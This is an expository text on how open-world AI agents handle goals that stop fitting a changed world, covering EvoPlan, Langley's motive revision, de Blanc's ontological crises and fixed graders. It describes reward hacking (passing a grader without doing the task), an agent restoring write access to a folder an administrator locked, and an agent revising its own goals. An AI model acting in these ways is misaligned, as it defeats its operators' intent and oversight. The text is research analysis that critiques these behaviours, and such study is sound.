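One of the Angry Birds changes comes closer to producing a borderline object by giving some pigs or blocks a new color. The game describes each object to the agent by its outline and colors, so an agent that recognizes pigs by color has to decide whether an oddly colored one counts. The rules settle the question, though, because the player passes a level only by destroying every pig. A failed attempt therefore provides a clue, whereas nothing in the crafting game corrects an agent that leaves out the bamboo.

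### Matching synonyms

A recent experiment did make the words in a goal differ from the planner's words. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot planner in which a language model proposes plans and a separate program checks them. They tested it on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In the mismatched version, the goals used HOT, CLEAN and COOL, while the actions used HEATED, WASHED and CHILLED.

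A classical planner treats these as unrelated symbols. Fast Downward, a standard classical planner, solved all 59 tasks whose goal terms also appeared in the actions, but none of the 75 that involved heating, cleaning or cooling.

EvoPlan handles the mismatch in these steps:

1. The language model matches each goal term to a term in the domain model, such as HOT to HEATED.
2. The system rewrites the goal with the matching terms.
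3. The language model proposes a plan, and the checker simulates it and reports the first action whose preconditions fail.
4. An invalid plan scores $0.1 + 0.7k/n$, where $k$ of its $n$ actions ran before the first failure. A ten-step plan that fails after three steps scores 0.31.
5. The language model revises earlier plans, using the scores and error reports, until one is valid.

Using the model Qwen3-32B, EvoPlan solved 132 of 134 tasks (98.5%), whether the terms matched or not. NL-PDDL, an earlier system that writes its predicates in ordinary language, fell from 94% with matched terms to 91% with mismatched ones, a loss of about four tasks. Nukapotula and colleagues took NL-PDDL's figures from its developers' paper. The gap between the two systems is small, but both did far better than Fast Downward, which solved 44% of the mismatched tasks.

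Matching synonyms is the easy case because every goal term has exactly one counterpart, which applies in the cases the goal intends. A dictionary of three entries is then enough to translate the goal without losing anything. An example in the crafting game would be renaming wood "timber". Bamboo has no such entry, and fiber and resin have several possible counterparts, none clearly the best.

The checker can't verify that choice because it tests the plan against the rewritten goal. If the language model had matched HOT to WASHED, the checker would have accepted a plan to wash a potato that the user wanted hot. ALFWorld's simulator would expose the mistake by not recording a win, but in a real kitchen the user would have to notice it.

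The matching also relies on words having their usual meanings. In another test, the goals and actions of a block-stacking task used misleading words, such as "craves" for one block being on top of another. Fast Downward, which ignores what words mean in English, solved every problem. EvoPlan with Qwen3-32B solved 74.0%, down from 99.7% with the ordinary names. With Gemma 4 31B, EvoPlan solved all the problems with misleading words.

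### Should an agent revise its own goals?

When a goal no longer has a clear meaning or can no longer be achieved, someone has to revise it. Langley argued in 2022 that a full theory of open-world learning must explain how an agent could revise its own goals. An agent's knowledge of categories, places, skills and natural processes is descriptive. To decide what to do, the agent also needs prescriptive knowledge, which Langley calls *motives*. A motive gives the value of a kind of situation or activity under certain conditions, so it is more general than a goal such as storing wood. Motives refer to the agent's model of the world, but correcting that model doesn't determine what the motives should be.

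Langley gives the example of a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest. If damage to its rotors shortens its range, a more accurate model of the rotors won't let the drone reach distant targets again. He compares the drone to an Olympic runner with a badly injured knee, who might learn to value golf or mentoring young athletes.

Langley outlines several ways an agent's motives could change. It could lower its aspirations when it can no longer reach its old level, and raise them when it does better than before. It could also change the value of an existing motive or the conditions that activate it, form new motives around newly learned skills, or imitate motives it infers from other agents' behavior. He calls this unexplored territory and doesn't develop any of these mechanisms in detail.

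The argument works as an account of autonomy, since people do revise their ambitions, but it doesn't show that a machine built for a purpose should revise its goal. Unlike the runner's ambitions, the drone's mission belongs to the people who sent it, and they are the ones who know whether half a survey is worth having.

Langley himself points out that if an agent sets its own criteria, nobody can specify an external measure of success, and the agent might assign a high value to everything. He suggests allowing only gradual changes, but these can add up. An agent that lowers the weight of one objective by 1% a week will have cut it by about 41% after a year.

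The case for leaving such decisions to people is weaker when nobody can be reached, as may happen deep in a forest. The operators can prepare by ranking fallback goals before launch or by permitting the drone to abort. Aborting earns half a point in the military scenario of Chadwick and colleagues. The drone could also accept a lower score on the operators' own scale, for example by surveying only the nearest 60 of 100 sites, without changing what counts as a good survey.

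Borderline objects are often easier to resolve, because one question to the user would settle whether to store the bamboo, and TAPAS already asks users for facts it lacks. But an agent that asked about every unfamiliar item would be little use, so an agent also needs some way to estimate what the old goal implies in the new world.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposes a mathematical method for handling goals stated in terms that no longer fit. De Blanc calls an agent's model of its environment its *ontology*. An *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent replaces that model and its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, suppose an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't have atoms among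 its basic objects, its goal is no longer defined.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, since the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment itself. The signal is only a proxy for it, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces the signal.

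His method instead translates the *utility function*, which assigns a value to each state. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A map $\phi$ assigns every new state $s$ a probability distribution over old states $o$, and the new utility is the expected old utility:

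$$U_1(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a map $\psi$ in the other direction. If the maps are good, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back and get nearly the same answer as from the new model. The reverse should also work, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. The best pair of maps minimizes

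$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the correct one, added up over all states. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, but the explanation beside it and the sizes of the matrices support the form above.)

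De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A search from random starting points found several possible maps, and the table below shows the one from the best of ten runs. The last column adds an invented goal, standing in the left half of the corridor.

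| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "left half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the agent walks to the new right end, which is the intuitive result. For the invented goal, the middle cell is a borderline case like the bamboo, and the method gives it half the value. That number reflects how the cell behaves in the two models, but a user who said "left half" might firmly include or exclude the middle cell.

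Even the right end may be the wrong goal. De Blanc mentions a less plausible reading in which the agent should stop one cell short of it, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. That cell is three steps from the left end, just as the old right end was. The method favors the last cell because it looks and behaves like the old right end. This is correct if the user wanted the agent against the wall, but wrong if the user wanted it three steps from a door on the left. Neither model includes the user's reason for choosing the goal.

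The method sometimes gives no way to choose between maps. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels. Suppose the crafting game has two identical chests, one belonging to Ann and one to Ben, and nothing the agent can see or do depends on who owns which. Swapping the owners throughout the old model leaves its matrices unchanged. If the goal is to fill Ann's chest, a map that confuses the owners therefore gets the same score as the right one.

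De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover a new action such as lending in Monopoly. He expects that in practice programmers will define a family of possible models and translate the goal to all of them before turning the agent on. The programmers would then have to anticipate the range of possible worlds, which is the difficulty open-world research began with.

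He also leaves open the more basic choice of whether to use one large model, assign utilities to only some of its states and let the agent generalize to the rest. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### What a fixed grader can miss

A grading script, like a reward signal, is a proxy for what somebody wants. Suppose a script for the crafting task counts the wood outside the chest and passes the agent if there is none. An agent that burned all the wood would pass, and so would one that turned it into planks, if the script didn't count planks as wood.

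To guard against such shortcuts, AGNI discards a changed task if any of GPT-5.5's eight attempts shows *reward hacking*, satisfying the grader without doing the task. This makes the adaptation scores easier to interpret. But it also removes cases in which the changed environment means the grader no longer matches the goal, so the scores don't show how common those cases are.

The filter can also miss rare shortcuts. If GPT-5.5 hacked the reward in 5% of its attempts at a task, the probability of all eight attempts being clean would be $0.95^8$, or about 0.66. Other models may find shortcuts that GPT-5.5 never tried.

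A fixed grader can also fail to account for the reason for a change. For example, when a folder the agent needs has become read-only, Singh and colleagues count it as adaptation if the agent restores write access and completes the task. That is reasonable if the change was accidental. But if an administrator locked the folder to protect its contents, the agent should save its work elsewhere or ask. The two situations can look the same from the terminal, and a script that checks only the finished file passes the agent in both.

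Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task while wasting resources, doing harm or breaking operating rules, and they recommend evaluating its behavior as well as the outcome. For example, they propose planting off-limits resources and checking whether agents leave them alone.
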